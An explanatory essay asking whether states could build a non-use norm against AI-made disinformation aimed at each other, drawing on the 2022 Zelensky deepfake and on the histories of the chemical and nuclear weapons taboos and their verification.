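# Could States Build a Norm Against Using Synthetic Disinformation on Each Other?

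## What is a non-use norm, and what would this one forbid?

A non-use norm is a shared expectation that states will not use a particular means against one another, even if they are free to own it. Chemical and nuclear weapons are the usual examples. Governments stockpiled both in huge quantities, yet most came to see using either as something a state does not do. Whether a similar norm could form against AI-made falsehoods aimed at foreign publics and leaders is a newer question. An incident from the first weeks of the full-scale war in Ukraine gives a fair idea of what such a norm would forbid.

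On 16 March 2022 hackers broke into the systems of the television channel Ukraine 24. They ran a message on the news ticker during a live broadcast and planted a video, about a minute long, on a news website. In the video, President Volodymyr Zelensky appeared to stand at a podium and tell Ukrainians to surrender. One line, in the translation carried by the Fijian broadcaster FBC News, was "This war is not worth dying for." The video was a deepfake, meaning video, audio or images made or altered with AI to show a person or event falsely but convincingly. This one was not very convincing, since the body barely moved and viewers soon noticed that the accent was off, according to Michigan Public's *Deepfake video of Zelenskyy could be 'tip of the iceberg'* (2022), an NPR report from the same day. Zelensky's officials had been warning of such a fake for weeks, and he replied on Telegram that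 Ukrainians did not plan to lay down any arms. Facebook, YouTube and Twitter removed the clip, but it kept spreading on Russian social media.

Nobody could say that day who had made the video. DFRLab's *AI tools usage for disinformation in the war in Ukraine* (2024), a survey from the Atlantic Council's digital forensics team, attributes it to "pro-Russian actors", a broader term than the Russian government. *Deepfakes and International Conflict* (2023), a Brookings Institution policy brief by Byman, Gao and colleagues, attributes it to Russia.

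A non-use norm puts one means off limits while leaving alone others that may do as much harm. Armies that readily shell trenches, for example, have mostly come to treat gas as out of bounds. In the case of the Zelensky video, whoever made it, the objection would be to using AI to make the lie. Hacking a broadcaster is already a crime nearly everywhere, and it would have been just as much of a crime if the hackers had posted a genuine speech. A rule against all wartime deceit would ask states to give up something they have always done. Byman and colleagues go back to Octavian, who used poetry and coins to paint Mark Antony as a philandering drunk, and to the SS officers who put on Polish uniforms in 1939, seized a radio station and broadcast a message against Germany to give Hitler a pretext for invasion.

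### Law, norm and taboo

A norm is looser than an international law, which is a rule that states have bound themselves to, usually by treaty. The political scientists Finnemore and Sikkink (1998), in *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, define a norm as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity", and the identity can be as broad as "state" or as narrow as "liberal state". On their account, a sense of "ought" separates norms from other kinds of rule. People who share a norm think worse of anyone who breaks it.

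A taboo is a norm in its strongest form, one that people find shameful to break and seldom even consider breaking. *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (Tannenwald, 2005), a study of how the nuclear taboo developed, describes a taboo as a prohibition on something dangerous, with awful or unknowable consequences expected if anyone violates it. The line is also clear, since a state has either used a nuclear weapon or it hasn't. The taboo exists partly because people believe it does. Leaders began using the word in the early 1950s, when there was hardly any record of non-use.

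A taboo can exist without a legal ban. When Tannenwald wrote, no treaty explicitly banned the use of nuclear weapons, and the United States and other nuclear powers had consistently voted against the UN General Assembly's repeated resolutions calling it illegal. Yet the inhibition against using them was strong. A 2017 treaty does ban their use, but the nuclear-armed states have not joined it. A government can also sign a ban on something and feel no shame at doing it.

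Norms also differ from habits. For Tannenwald, the taboo is the belief about non-use, not the non-use itself, which might have other causes. With synthetic disinformation, it could be easy to mistake one for the other. DFRLab judged that, up to April 2024, AI-manipulated videos of the war had yet to fool a broad audience. If governments stopped using such videos because they didn't work, their restraint would be prudence rather than a norm, and it would last only until the videos became convincing.

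### Owning and using

Both weapons taboos forbid use, and the nuclear one forbids only use. In *The Nuclear Taboo*, a 2007 book on the American side, Tannenwald defines "use" as any dropping or launching of a nuclear weapon other than in a test. The book tries to explain why using these weapons became steadily less acceptable over the same decades in which governments were buying more of them. At the height of the arms race, the world held nearly 70,000.

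A ban on possessing deepfake tools would be hopeless because they are too easy to build. Byman and colleagues describe the method that was standard when they wrote, the generative adversarial network, in which one program generates images and another, which has real images for comparison, tries to detect the fakes. The generator uses the results to improve its next attempt, and the process repeats until neither program improves. Researchers at Northwestern University built such a system, called TREAD, from free, publicly available code. It needs 15 to 20 minutes of video of an actor, a good headshot of the target and a recording of the target's voice. After some hours of training, it makes the target appear to say, in the target's own voice, whatever the actor says on camera. The researchers used it to make Abu Mohammad al-Adnani, a dead Islamic State leader, appear to deliver words that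 the Syrian president Bashar al-Assad had spoken. They estimated in 2023 that suitable hardware might cost no more than $10,000 and that the intelligence service of virtually any country could build a similar system.

No treaty will take that away from anyone, and the techniques have many innocent uses. A norm against use has less to control. It could allow the Adnani clip as a test and forbid an agency only from sending it to Islamic State fighters as genuine.

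### How norms spread, and how they survive violations

Finnemore and Sikkink describe a three-stage life cycle for norms. In the first stage, emergence, campaigners called norm entrepreneurs try to persuade a critical mass of governments that a tolerated practice is wrong. In the second, the cascade, other governments follow quickly, often without domestic pressure, because they want to gain legitimacy, conform and earn the esteem of their peers. In the third, internalisation, the norm becomes so ordinary that officials no longer debate whether to follow it.

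Norms rarely reach the tipping point between emergence and cascade before about a third of the world's states have adopted them, and many never reach it. Women's suffrage took more than eighty years to spread to the first twenty countries, then another twenty years to spread to some forty-eight more. It also matters which states join. A state is "critical" if the norm's purpose would suffer without it. Britain and France made land mines, so they did more for the 1997 mine ban by joining than a country with no mines could have done. A norm can spread without every state, as the mine norm did without the United States.

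Real norms are messier than this scheme. *Five questions on the logic of nuclear nonuse*, from IGCC, a University of California institute that studies conflict, describes newer research in which people face many contradictory norms, negotiate between them and sometimes use them as tools. On this view, the nuclear taboo has to compete with the idea that one small, precise nuclear strike might kill fewer people than a long conventional battle. A norm against synthetic disinformation could face similar competition. An officer who wants to fake a surrender order could argue that it might take a town without a shot, and might be right.

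One violation, or even several, does not show that a norm is dead. Finnemore and Sikkink separate the question of whether a norm exists from whether states obey it, since otherwise nobody could ask what effect the norm has. Their evidence that a norm exists is mostly what states say when it is broken, including disapproval from onlookers and excuses from the violator. The United States kept using land mines in South Korea but also kept explaining why it had to, which would have been unnecessary without a norm against mines. The ban on gas has survived several breaches in much the same way. A norm is in real trouble when violators stop making excuses and other states stop objecting.

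This test works less well for covert lies. When a government denies gassing a village, it concedes, at least publicly, that gassing villages is shameful. Denying a fake video may concede nothing, because the video only works while people believe it is real, so denial is part of the technique. Better evidence would come after exposure, from how the culprit behaves and whether other states treat the fake as scandalous or routine. DFRLab found that after the Zelensky video failed, pro-Kremlin Telegram channels started calling it a fake themselves, while boasting that it had still got some Ukrainian troops to surrender. That doesn't look much like shame, but it is weak evidence about the Russian state, since a Telegram channel can boast about things that a foreign ministry would deny.

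### Which acts the rule would cover

Synthetic disinformation is deliberately false content, made wholly or partly with AI, that somebody spreads to deceive. The definition excludes honest mistakes, falsehoods made entirely without AI, and false content spread without intent to deceive.

The words "deliberately false" exclude honest mistakes. An embassy that reposts a fake because its staff thought it was real has been careless but has not deceived anyone on purpose. Leaving the post up after learning the truth is harder to excuse.

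The phrase "in order to deceive" excludes open propaganda, however nasty. EDMO, the European Digital Media Observatory, quotes an expert in political communication on the kind of mocking content that Russia has aimed at Ukraine, and that Iran turned to after the American and Israeli attacks of February 2026. Such material works by ridicule and constant humiliation, and doesn't try to persuade anyone that it is true. A cartoonish AI video of an enemy leader in a clown suit may be contemptible, but it doesn't make viewers believe the leader wore one. The phrase also excludes a government's labelled use of AI, such as a foreign minister's speech dubbed into Hindi with a cloned voice and a notice saying so.

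The words "partly with AI" extend the definition to fakes that are mostly genuine, as many are. The Ukrainian Week describes one from early 2026 that opens with a real press conference by Kirsty Coventry, president of the International Olympic Committee. A few seconds in, an AI clone replaces her voice and begins insulting Ukrainian athletes. The definition plainly covers that video. A harder case is the network of TikTok videos accusing Ukrainian leaders of corruption. According to DFRLab, the Russian producers used AI narration with neutral accents to hide where they came from. If the accusations were knowingly false, the definition covers these videos too, even though the AI only read the script. A rule confined to deepfakes would not.

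The norm would not cover some deceptions, however harmful they are. DFRLab also describes a clip of "Ukrainian soldiers" firing at a woman and child, which actors in Ukrainian uniforms staged on Russian-held ground. Because the clip was made without AI, it would not breach the norm. An obvious objection is that the norm would forbid one way of faking an atrocity and allow another that works just as well. Part of the answer is that the weapons norms have the same defect. Tannenwald points out that the line between nuclear and conventional arms did not always exist, and that people had to create it and then defend it against smaller and smaller bombs. An arbitrary line can hold if enough governments want it to. Still, a state that can switch to hired actors gives up little by renouncing deepfakes, so the norm gives that state's targets little protection.

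The rule would ban synthetic disinformation, not influence operations in general. An influence operation is an organised effort by a state or its agents to change what a foreign audience believes or does, often with its source hidden. It may spread synthetic disinformation, but it can also rely entirely on true stories. *Attributing Russian Information Influence Operations* (Smith, Pamment and colleagues, 2026), a joint study by a NATO-accredited centre in Riga and a Ukrainian government centre, reproduces a definition of foreign information manipulation as "mostly non-illegal" behaviour. The rule would therefore ban one part of a mostly lawful activity.

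The norm would cover only what states do to foreign audiences, whether a nation, a brigade or a single minister on a video call. It would not cover governments that deceive their own citizens, though they may do more damage, and Byman and colleagues remark that regimes often aim their disinformation mainly at their own people. The norm would bind democracies too. In *Government Use of Deepfakes*, Byman, Linna and Subrahmanian work through scenarios in which democratic governments might be tempted to use deepfakes. They advise against it in general, mainly because such governments would lose credibility if they were discovered, but they allow that rare cases might deserve serious thought.

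The actor must be a state or its proxy, meaning a company, media outlet or group that acts for a state while appearing separate from it. Smith and colleagues borrow Jason Healey's scale for cyberattacks, which runs from operations that a government tries to stop, through ones it ignores, encourages, shapes, coordinates or orders, to ones its own staff carry out. Operations that a government coordinates, with technical or tactical help, clearly involve a proxy, while those it merely ignores do not. "Shaped" operations, in which the state offers some informal support, are borderline, and any agreement would have to specify whether it covers them. The "pro-Russian actors" behind the Zelensky video could belong almost anywhere on the scale, and the norm would not apply to them unless they acted for Moscow.

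### Three tests

Scholars who have studied gas and nuclear weapons disagree about how much each cause mattered, but three conditions recur in their accounts and can serve as tests for any new non-use norm.

1. Moral entrepreneurs, the people or organisations that campaign to make others see a practice as wrong. Finnemore and Sikkink trace the protection of the wounded in war to one man, the Genevan banker Henry Dunant, who saw the battle of Solferino in 1859. Tannenwald gives much of the credit for the nuclear taboo to a grassroots movement and to states without the bomb, who pressed for it against American resistance.
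2. Mutual vulnerability, a situation in which each side could be badly hurt by the other's use of the same means. Tannenwald accepts that the stalemate between the superpowers helped, but dates its effect to the 1960s, after a tentative taboo had already appeared.
3. Verification, or checking whether a party is keeping its commitment. Finnemore and Sikkink observe that written rules on chemical and biological weapons made it clear what counted as a violation, and so allowed states to coordinate sanctions and intrusive inspections in Iraq after the 1991 Gulf War.

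## How did the chemical weapons taboo form, and why did it survive violations?

Governments banned gas shells before any army had an effective one. In 1899 Russia, an agrarian country worried by the industrialization of armaments, called a peace conference in The Hague. The delegates could not agree to limit armaments, but they wrote rules for fighting, and in one short declaration they promised not to use projectiles whose "sole object" was to spread "asphyxiating or deleterious gases". Under the full text, published by the ICRC as *Declaration (IV,2) concerning Asphyxiating Gases*, the promise bound only the states that accepted it and lapsed as soon as a state that had not accepted it joined the war.

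In a radio interview for BackStory's *The Thin Red Line*, Richard Price, the political scientist who wrote *The Chemical Weapons Taboo*, describes the 1899 Hague ban as "almost a throwaway". No country had the weapon, so none gave anything up. The American delegation still refused to join, both in 1899 and at the second Hague conference in 1907. One American remarked that other delegates had begun to "attach odium" to the refusal. In *A genealogy of the chemical weapons taboo*, Price (1995) takes this as an early sign of a norm.

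### From Ypres to Geneva

The ban failed its first test at Ypres, Belgium, in April 1915, when German troops released chlorine from cylinders and let the wind carry it into the Allied trenches. Germany argued that the declaration did not apply because cylinders were not projectiles. Mattox, in *The Moral Status of Chemical Weapons*, a study of the wartime arguments, calls this hair-splitting. He is right, but Germany was also reading a badly drafted sentence accurately. It had a weaker case under a separate Hague rule against poison of any kind.

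The Allies denounced Germany's use of gas but soon used it themselves. One British general, Charles Ferguson, called it a cowardly form of warfare but argued that Britain had to use it, because it could not win without putting more of the enemy out of action than it lost of its own men. The old rule slowed the escalation a little. French commanders held back their phosgene shells until the crisis at Verdun in February 1916, and the head of the French chemical services later argued that the French had waited for the Germans to fire something as toxic. By the end of the war, on some estimates, 40 per cent of artillery shells carried chemicals. Gas caused about 1.29 million casualties, of whom roughly 93 per cent survived.

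When Britain raised the subject of gas at the League of Nations in 1920, a commission of officers saw no case for a new ban. They replied that gas was cruel, "though not more so than certain other methods commonly employed", and that only its use on non-combatants would be barbarous. The League's Council condemned gas anyway. *The 1925 Geneva Protocol* (Zanders 2025), a centenary history, attributes this partly to the press, which knew the item was on the agenda. Lord Robert Cecil, a British politician and one of the League's main architects, kept bringing the subject back. In a 1921 speech he argued from the officers' own premises that if gas was a great evil and nobody could confine it to soldiers, doing nothing made no sense. He dwelt on poison bombs falling on cities.

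A treaty from the Washington Naval Conference of 1921–22 would have outlawed chemical warfare, but it never took effect because France objected to its rules on submarines. In 1925, a Geneva conference on the arms trade adopted a one-page Protocol that banned the wartime use of poisonous gases and "bacteriological methods". It left governments free to make and store both.

Zanders stresses that the Protocol was a contract among its parties, so if one of them used gas, its victim could reply with gas. Parties owed nothing to enemies outside the agreement, such as insurgent groups or people under colonial rule. Many governments stated this in reservations when they joined, as France did in 1926. According to NTI's *Geneva Protocol*, the result was a no-first-use agreement that had no means of verification and left compliance to each state. Governments that wanted to keep the right to reply with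 gas had a strong reason to keep a stockpile.

### Gas in the colonies, none in Normandy

From December 1935, Italian aircraft dropped and sprayed mustard gas on Ethiopian soldiers and villagers, although both countries had joined the Geneva Protocol. Italy told the League of Nations that it was punishing Ethiopian atrocities. The US military denied that gas used on an unprepared enemy in a colonial war offered many lessons. Governments also mostly ignored reports that Japan was gassing Chinese troops. Yet when rumours of gas came out of the Spanish Civil War in 1936, Britain sent diplomats to investigate and to warn of grave consequences, even for gas used in reprisal. Price puts the Chinese and Spanish cases side by side in his notes, and the difference in response is hard to explain except by where the victims lived.

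Almost everyone expected the Second World War to be a chemical war. In the BackStory interview, Price explains that the ban helped prevent one indirectly, by discouraging preparation. When American officers asked for money to prepare for gas warfare, President Roosevelt replied that the United States was not supposed to use gas, and they did not get the money. Commanders who had not prepared then assumed that the enemy was better equipped, so they did not want to use gas first. German commanders assumed the same about the Allies. Hitler, who murdered millions in gas chambers, never ordered a gas attack on the D-Day beaches, where it might have been decisive.

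Price (2013), in *The World's Red Line*, accepts that fear of retaliation was the main reason Hitler did not use gas on the battlefield. But people later remembered that he had held back and forgot why. At a US Senate hearing on Iraq, a speaker remarked that gas must be especially bad because even Hitler had not used it, and nobody in the room knew the reason he hadn't.

The hearing concerned the worst breach since 1918. During its war with Iran from 1980 to 1988, Iraq used mustard gas, sarin and tabun, mostly on soldiers, and in 1988 it gassed thousands of Kurdish civilians at Halabja. Foreign governments reacted weakly, and the Reagan administration played the matter down. For years Iraq denied using chemical weapons. Its foreign minister, Tariq Aziz, admitted it in July 1988 but claimed that Iran had used them first.

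### Was it the cruelty?

Price doubts that the taboo formed because gas is a uniquely horrible way to die. Soldiers who lived through the gas attacks disagreed about them. Mattox quotes a British sergeant major who wrote that his men died at Ypres "like rats in a trap" and that losing as many in a fight would have hurt less. But in *All Quiet on the Western Front* tanks stand for the horror of war, and in 1926 the American Legion, a veterans' organisation, called gas "one of the most humane weapons of warfare". Given this disagreement, cruelty alone does not explain the taboo.

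Price attributes much of the taboo to the timing of the ban. New weapons usually provoke outrage and then gradually gain acceptance, as the crossbow and the submarine did. Gas was already illegal when armies first used it on a large scale, so every use became a scandal, even against soldiers in a trench. Bombs and shells caused comparable outrage only when aimed at civilians, the wounded or the shipwrecked.

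Luck also helped the taboo survive a good deal. Truman did not share Roosevelt's dislike of gas and might have used it if the Pacific war had lasted another year or two. Britain might have used it against a German landing, but neither situation arose. Since few civilians ever experienced a gas attack, the public never got used to gas as it did to bombing, and each new attack still shocks people.

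The third strand is the idea that "civilized" states do not use gas. The Protocol's preamble appeals to "the general opinion of the civilized world", and Price argues that rejecting gas became a mark of belonging to that world. This shamed governments that wanted to belong, but it left peoples considered uncivilized unprotected. In 1919 Winston Churchill was "strongly in favor" of using gas on "uncivilised tribes", though he added that it need not be the deadliest kind. By the 1980s chemical weapons were known as the "poor man's atomic bomb", and several Arab governments claimed the right to keep them for as long as Israel kept its suspected nuclear arsenal. The great powers resisted, and possession came to mark a state as a pariah.

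One rival explanation to Price's is that great powers gave up gas because it was not much use. Wind can blow it back, masks and suits blunt it, and it is dangerous to store and move. Mattox suspects that commanders simply found it more trouble than it was worth and let their governments take the moral credit. This explanation fits modern armies with precision weapons much better than it fits 1945, when the American general Alden Waitt judged gas the most promising weapon against Japanese soldiers dug into caves. It also does not explain why armies improved aircraft, which were unimpressive in 1914, but did not persevere with gas in the same way.

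The other rival explanation is fear of retaliation, and the list of breaches supports it fairly well. Ethiopians, Chinese soldiers, Kurdish villagers and later Syrian rebels had little or no gas to retaliate with, and neither did Iran when Iraq first attacked it. But deterrence can't explain the wars in which a state with gas held back against an enemy without it, and Price counts scores of them. In Vietnam the United States used tear gas and defoliants, which it insisted were not chemical weapons, but no mustard or nerve gas.

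The breaches are also a problem for Price's theory, because a stigma that gives way whenever the victim is weak does not protect the people who most need it. The early ban can't have been sufficient either, since the same 1899 conference prohibited dropping explosives from balloons, and that did not stop the bombing of cities. Something about gas in particular may have made its stigma last. Moon (2008), in *The development of the norm against the use of poison*, attributes this to a much older taboo on poison, which soldiers associated with treachery and invisible killing. Price agrees that the Hague delegates outlawed poison without debate, but treats gas as a separate story because they discussed it under its own declaration.

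The explanations are more compatible than their supporters suggest. Fear of retaliation was probably the main reason for restraint in 1939–45. But part of the generals' fear came from their own unreadiness for chemical war, which was partly a result of the Protocol.

### How the inspectors work

Iraq's attacks prompted governments to strengthen the ban after decades of diplomacy had failed to do so. In January 1989 governments met in Paris to reaffirm the Protocol, and by 1992 negotiators had finished the Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997. It bans making, storing and using chemical weapons, and requires owners to destroy what they have. According to the EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium's *Evolution of the Norm against Chemical Weapons*, 193 states belong. Members promise "never under any circumstances" to use the weapons, so one state's breach no longer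 entitles another to reply in kind. The Convention also treats any toxic chemical as a weapon if somebody uses its toxicity to kill or harm. Chlorine is therefore legal in a water plant but not in a bomb, which closes the gap that Germany used in 1915.

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), in The Hague, checks compliance. Each new member has thirty days to list its chemical weapons, the places where it keeps them and the plants that made them. Inspectors visit those places, check the list against what they find, and watch the weapons being destroyed.

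Members also declare civilian plants that handle chemicals of concern, which the Convention sorts into three schedules. Schedule 1 contains agents such as sarin that have almost no peaceful use, and Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry uses in bulk. Inspectors routinely visit a selection of declared plants every year. In 2025, according to the OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026), they carried out 200 such inspections in 39 countries, 130 of them at factories that make no scheduled chemicals. If they have doubts, they can take samples and send portions to at least two approved laboratories, so that a finding does not rest on one country's chemists.

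Routine inspections cover only what a government has declared. To reach everything else, the Convention lets any member demand a challenge inspection at any site in another member's territory, and the accused state cannot refuse. The OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only by a three-quarters vote within twelve hours. The accused state may hide secrets unrelated to chemicals, but it must make a reasonable effort to show that it is not cheating. No state used this power in the Convention's first quarter-century, probably because an accuser has to reveal what it knows and will look foolish if the inspectors find nothing.

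After an alleged attack, a member can ask for an investigation. Inspectors interview casualties and witnesses, collect soil, tissue and pieces of the munition, and record who has held each item since it was collected. If the alleged attack took place in a country that is not a member, the UN Secretary-General can send a team under a procedure that grew out of the inquiries into Iraq.

Identifying the attacker is a separate task. In 2018 the members gave the OPCW a standing mandate to do it, but only for Syria. The work is slow. In January 2026 its investigators reported on an attack at Kafr Zeita on 1 October 2016. They found "reasonable grounds" to conclude that a helicopter under the control of the Syrian air force's Tiger Forces had dropped at least one yellow cylinder of gas onto a cave system, injuring 35 people. The inquiry took 21 months, and the report came more than nine years after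 the attack.

The record on disarmament is much better. Eight countries declared 72,304 metric tons of chemical agents, and on 7 July 2023 the OPCW certified that all of it had been destroyed. That figure excludes any stocks that governments failed to declare, as well as the munitions Japan abandoned in China, of which 149,378 out of 174,417 declared items had been destroyed by the end of January 2026.

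### Syria and after

In August 2013, rockets filled with sarin killed an estimated 1,400 people in Ghouta, near Damascus. President Bashar al-Assad's government and the rebels each denied responsibility. Under pressure from Russia and the United States, which was threatening air strikes, Syria joined the Convention and handed over 1,308 metric tons of chemical agents. In a blog post that October, Price (2013) argued that the attack had strengthened the taboo. Governments had reacted far more strongly than they had to Iraq's chemical attacks, and others had not rushed to imitate Ghouta.

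Koblentz (2026) notes in *Chemical Security Is National Security* that Assad kept using chemical weapons after inspectors had verified the destruction of Syria's declared stockpile. Sarin killed civilians in Khan Shaykhun in 2017, and chlorine killed civilians in Douma in 2018. The United States bombed Syria after each attack, and in 2021 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention suspended Syria's voting rights.

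Inspectors had doubted Syria's declaration since 2014. They listed 26 gaps in it and had closed only seven by March 2026. They could not prove that Assad had cheated until May 2026, after rebels had overthrown the government in December 2024 and the new authorities had let inspectors in. Abdulghany (2026), in *How Did Assad Deceive the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons?*, lists what they found: more than 70 rockets and aerial bombs, ingredients for sarin, and hexamine, a stabiliser that investigators had already used to connect Assad's forces with the Ghouta attack. Some of the rockets were the type used at Ghouta.

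Even a willing government is an imperfect partner. The OPCW had asked Syria to safeguard 75 undeclared cylinders at a base near Aleppo. When its team arrived in January 2026, the cylinders were gone, and Syrian officials said somebody had taken them to a scrapyard on 24 December. Syria's ambassador to the OPCW told Flatoff that a completely accurate declaration would probably never be possible (*New Chemical Weapons Cache Uncovered in Syria*, 2026). Still, members restored Syria's vote in July, inspectors verified the destruction of 42 bombs in August, and on 26 November Syria announced that it had destroyed the first of the chemical missiles.

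In Ukraine the breaches are smaller and more frequent. After three visits at Ukraine's request, OPCW experts confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained CS, a tear gas that police may use on crowds but that the Convention forbids as a method of warfare. The OPCW has no mandate to identify who used it. Russia denies using chemical weapons, accuses Ukraine of doing so, and in July 2025 asked for a visit of its own. In February 2026 five European governments announced that the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny, who died in prison in 2024, had been poisoned with epibatidine, a frog toxin that chemists can also synthesise. Russia replied with diplomatic notes and has always denied involvement in his death. There are also allegations of chemical weapons use in Sudan's civil war, which the OPCW cannot investigate on its own initiative.

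Governments accused of using chemical weapons still deny it. Price points out that Germany's defenders in the First World War went on to argue that gas was kinder than bayonets and shells, and that nobody argues this now. But governments now attack the investigators. When the Security Council discussed the discovery of chemical weapons in Syria, Russia's delegate dismissed the OPCW as an organisation that had long ago compromised itself, according to the United Nations' *‘Momentous Discovery’ Marks ‘Major Leap Forward’ in Accountability for Syria’s Chemical Weapons*. A government that takes this line ensures that states will never all accept a finding of guilt. The routine use of tear gas may be the greater danger to the taboo, since no government has reacted to the CS findings nearly as strongly as governments reacted to Ghouta. In October 2026, Koblentz reported that the United States had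 halted its funding for finding and destroying chemical weapons.

### What each condition contributed

Moral entrepreneurs mattered most in the 1920s, and some helped the taboo by accident. Cecil campaigned against gas. The US Chemical Warfare Service wanted a bigger budget, so it fed newspapers stories such as one the *New York Times* headlined "3 Drops of Poison Kill Any One They Touch" in 1921. The public responded by wanting gas banned. An essay in The New York Review of Books cites a 1922 poll in which Americans supported a ban almost unanimously. By 1926 the Service was telling reporters that the danger had been exaggerated. Its officers, together with chemists, the chemical industry and some veterans, kept the Senate from ratifying the Protocol, which the United States did not join until 1975.

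Mutual vulnerability kept gas off the battlefields of Europe in the Second World War. Later politicians treated this restraint as a moral fact, though it protected only those who could retaliate. It also gave the norm time to take hold, because a generation grew up without seeing gas used on people like themselves.

Verification came last. The norm had no inspectorate for 72 years after 1925, and governments created one because they already thought gas was shameful. Inspection then achieved two things that stigma alone had not. Inspectors supervised the destruction of the declared stockpiles, and they kept unanswered questions about Syria open for twelve years, so they had the records and laboratories to recognise the evidence when it turned up. They could not stop Assad from lying to them in 2013 or from using the weapons he had hidden.

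## How did the nuclear taboo form, and how strong is it?

Governments banned gas weapons before they had much use for them. No such ban existed for nuclear weapons when they were first built, and the United States used one before most people knew they existed. In surveys soon after the war, about 86 per cent of Americans approved of the bombing of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Henry Stimson, who had been secretary of war, wrote in 1947 that the bomb had seemed "as legitimate as any other" explosive weapon.

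No state has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. In a 1999 article, Tannenwald examined how much of that restraint came from a norm. She studied American decisions in the war against Japan in 1945, the Korean and Vietnam wars, and the 1991 war against Iraq. In all four, American leaders could have used nuclear weapons with little fear of nuclear retaliation, so ordinary deterrence is a poor explanation for the cases where they held back.

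On her account, the norm's regulative effect is to forbid states from using nuclear weapons first. The norm also has constitutive effects, which come from the categories it gives people to think with, such as "weapons of mass destruction" as opposed to "conventional" ones, or the "civilized" state that would never use them. It can also have unintended permissive effects, because fixing attention on one terrible weapon makes others look acceptable.

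### Four wars

In 1945 there was no norm against using nuclear weapons. American planes had burned Tokyo in March, killing 80,000 to 100,000 people, and the atomic bomb looked like more of the same. Officials generally assumed it would be used, and the few with doubts had to justify them. President Truman was more troubled than his reputation suggests. On 10 August, the day after Nagasaki, he ordered a halt to atomic bombing and told his cabinet that the thought of wiping out another 100,000 people was too horrible.

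Five years later, during the Korean War, attitudes toward the bomb had changed. A State Department official warned in November 1950 that it had "the status of a peculiar monster conceived by American cunning", and that world opinion would punish its use even if ordinary bombs could do the same damage. When Truman let slip to reporters that atomic weapons were under consideration, the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, hurried to Washington. The Joint Chiefs of Staff also objected on practical grounds, including the small stockpile and the shortage of good targets.

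Tannenwald suspects that some of these practical objections grew out of the moral ones. Officers who wanted to use the bomb saw plenty of targets in Korea where reluctant officers saw hardly any. The army had barely trained for nuclear fighting, partly because Truman had shown little enthusiasm for it. Roosevelt's dislike of gas had similarly left his officers unready for chemical war.

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, agreed with his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, that they would somehow have to destroy "the tabu which surrounds the use of atomic weapons". By then the United States had 1,187 nuclear weapons, up from 250 in 1949. In May the National Security Council approved a contingency plan for a major attack on China. As one general outlined it, American forces would drive Chinese soldiers out of their positions with mustard gas and then hit them with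 atomic weapons, which would have broken both the chemical and nuclear taboos. A few weeks later China accepted terms. Tannenwald concedes that luck played a large part in this outcome, and claims only that the norm prevented a casual decision and gained time.

In Vietnam the United States accepted defeat by a small country that had no nuclear weapons, and did not use its own. Small warheads could have wrecked ports, bridges and railways. McGeorge Bundy, who had advised Presidents Kennedy and Johnson, thought using them might have killed fewer people than the war did. Officials worried that nuclear use would draw China into the war. But Robert McNamara, the defence secretary, also thought first use was morally wrong and had privately advised both presidents against it, although official policy was to threaten it. In 1967 a White House aide listed seven ways to speed up the war. The aide marked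 the last one, creating a wasteland in North Vietnam with low-yield nuclear weapons, "virtually unthinkable".

Richard Nixon had fewer scruples about using nuclear weapons. In 1969 his adviser Henry Kissinger prepared a plan called Duck Hook for a massive attack on North Vietnam, possibly including nuclear strikes on the mountain passes of the Ho Chi Minh Trail. Nixon cancelled it after huge anti-war protests that October.

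By 1991, senior American officials hardly raised the question of using nuclear weapons. American and allied ships in the Persian Gulf carried nearly a thousand of them, and Iraqi troops massed in the desert were an almost ideal target for a small warhead. Yet President George H. W. Bush had decided the previous December not to use nuclear weapons even if Iraq attacked with chemical ones. "We just don't do things like that," his chief of staff, John Sununu, reportedly said. The Gulf War also shows the permissive effect most clearly. Coalition bombing destroyed Iraq's electricity and water supplies, and large numbers of civilians later died of disease and lack of food and medical care. Officials explained that conventional weapons could do as much damage as nuclear ones without the moral objections.

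### Evidence from people who disliked the norm

If leaders had weighed only practical advantages and disadvantages, we would expect their records to discuss only escalation risks, stockpiles and military value. The records discuss these at length, but they also contain what Tannenwald calls "taboo talk". Some officials expected others to penalize them for breaking the norm, while some thought using the bomb was simply wrong, whatever it might achieve. Tannenwald also finds that in 1945 those who doubted the bomb should be used had to justify themselves, but by the Vietnam War an official needed a good excuse even to study the nuclear option.

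The most convincing evidence for the norm comes from officials who resented it. Eisenhower and Dulles complained about it in secret meetings, where they had no foreign enemy to impress and no reason to invent an obstacle to their own plans. Dulles admitted in March 1953 that "in the present state of world opinion we could not use an A-bomb". Kenneth Nichols, the general in charge of the armed forces' nuclear weapons programme, wanted to use the weapons against China, partly to show that the United States would use anything in its arsenal. He was annoyed that people opposed this on moral grounds.

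Nixon and Eisenhower feared public anger over using nuclear weapons, but this does not by itself show a moral taboo, since politicians also fear public anger over taxes. Tannenwald accepts that public opinion fits both a cost-benefit account and a moral one, and she does not claim that the taboo explains most non-use. Her stronger argument is that the anger itself needs explaining, since there was almost none in 1945.

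### Who built it

Truman laid some of the groundwork, as Tannenwald describes in her 2005 study. In 1946 he put the bombs in the custody of a civilian commission and kept the decision to use them for the president alone. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, that January, called for eliminating atomic weapons. In 1948 a UN commission defined "weapons of mass destruction" to include atomic, radiological, and lethal chemical and biological weapons. American officials had supplied the original wording, and Vannevar Bush, who drafted it, recalled that he mainly had biological weapons in mind.

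When reports of radiation deaths came out of Japan in 1945, the War Department played them down, apparently because it feared that people would think of the bomb as a kind of poison gas.

The wider public stayed fairly quiet until the 1950s. In 1950 some 500 million people signed the Stockholm petition to ban the bomb, which the communist-led World Peace Council had started. The Soviet Union was building its own bombs, but its strategy relied on a huge conventional army, so a ban would have hurt the United States more. China's leaders also promoted the petition, hoping to keep American bombs out of Korea. Tannenwald calls this "normative power politics", in which a state tries to make its rival's best weapon look illegitimate. The campaign was cynical, but it worked partly because many of the signers sincerely wanted a ban.

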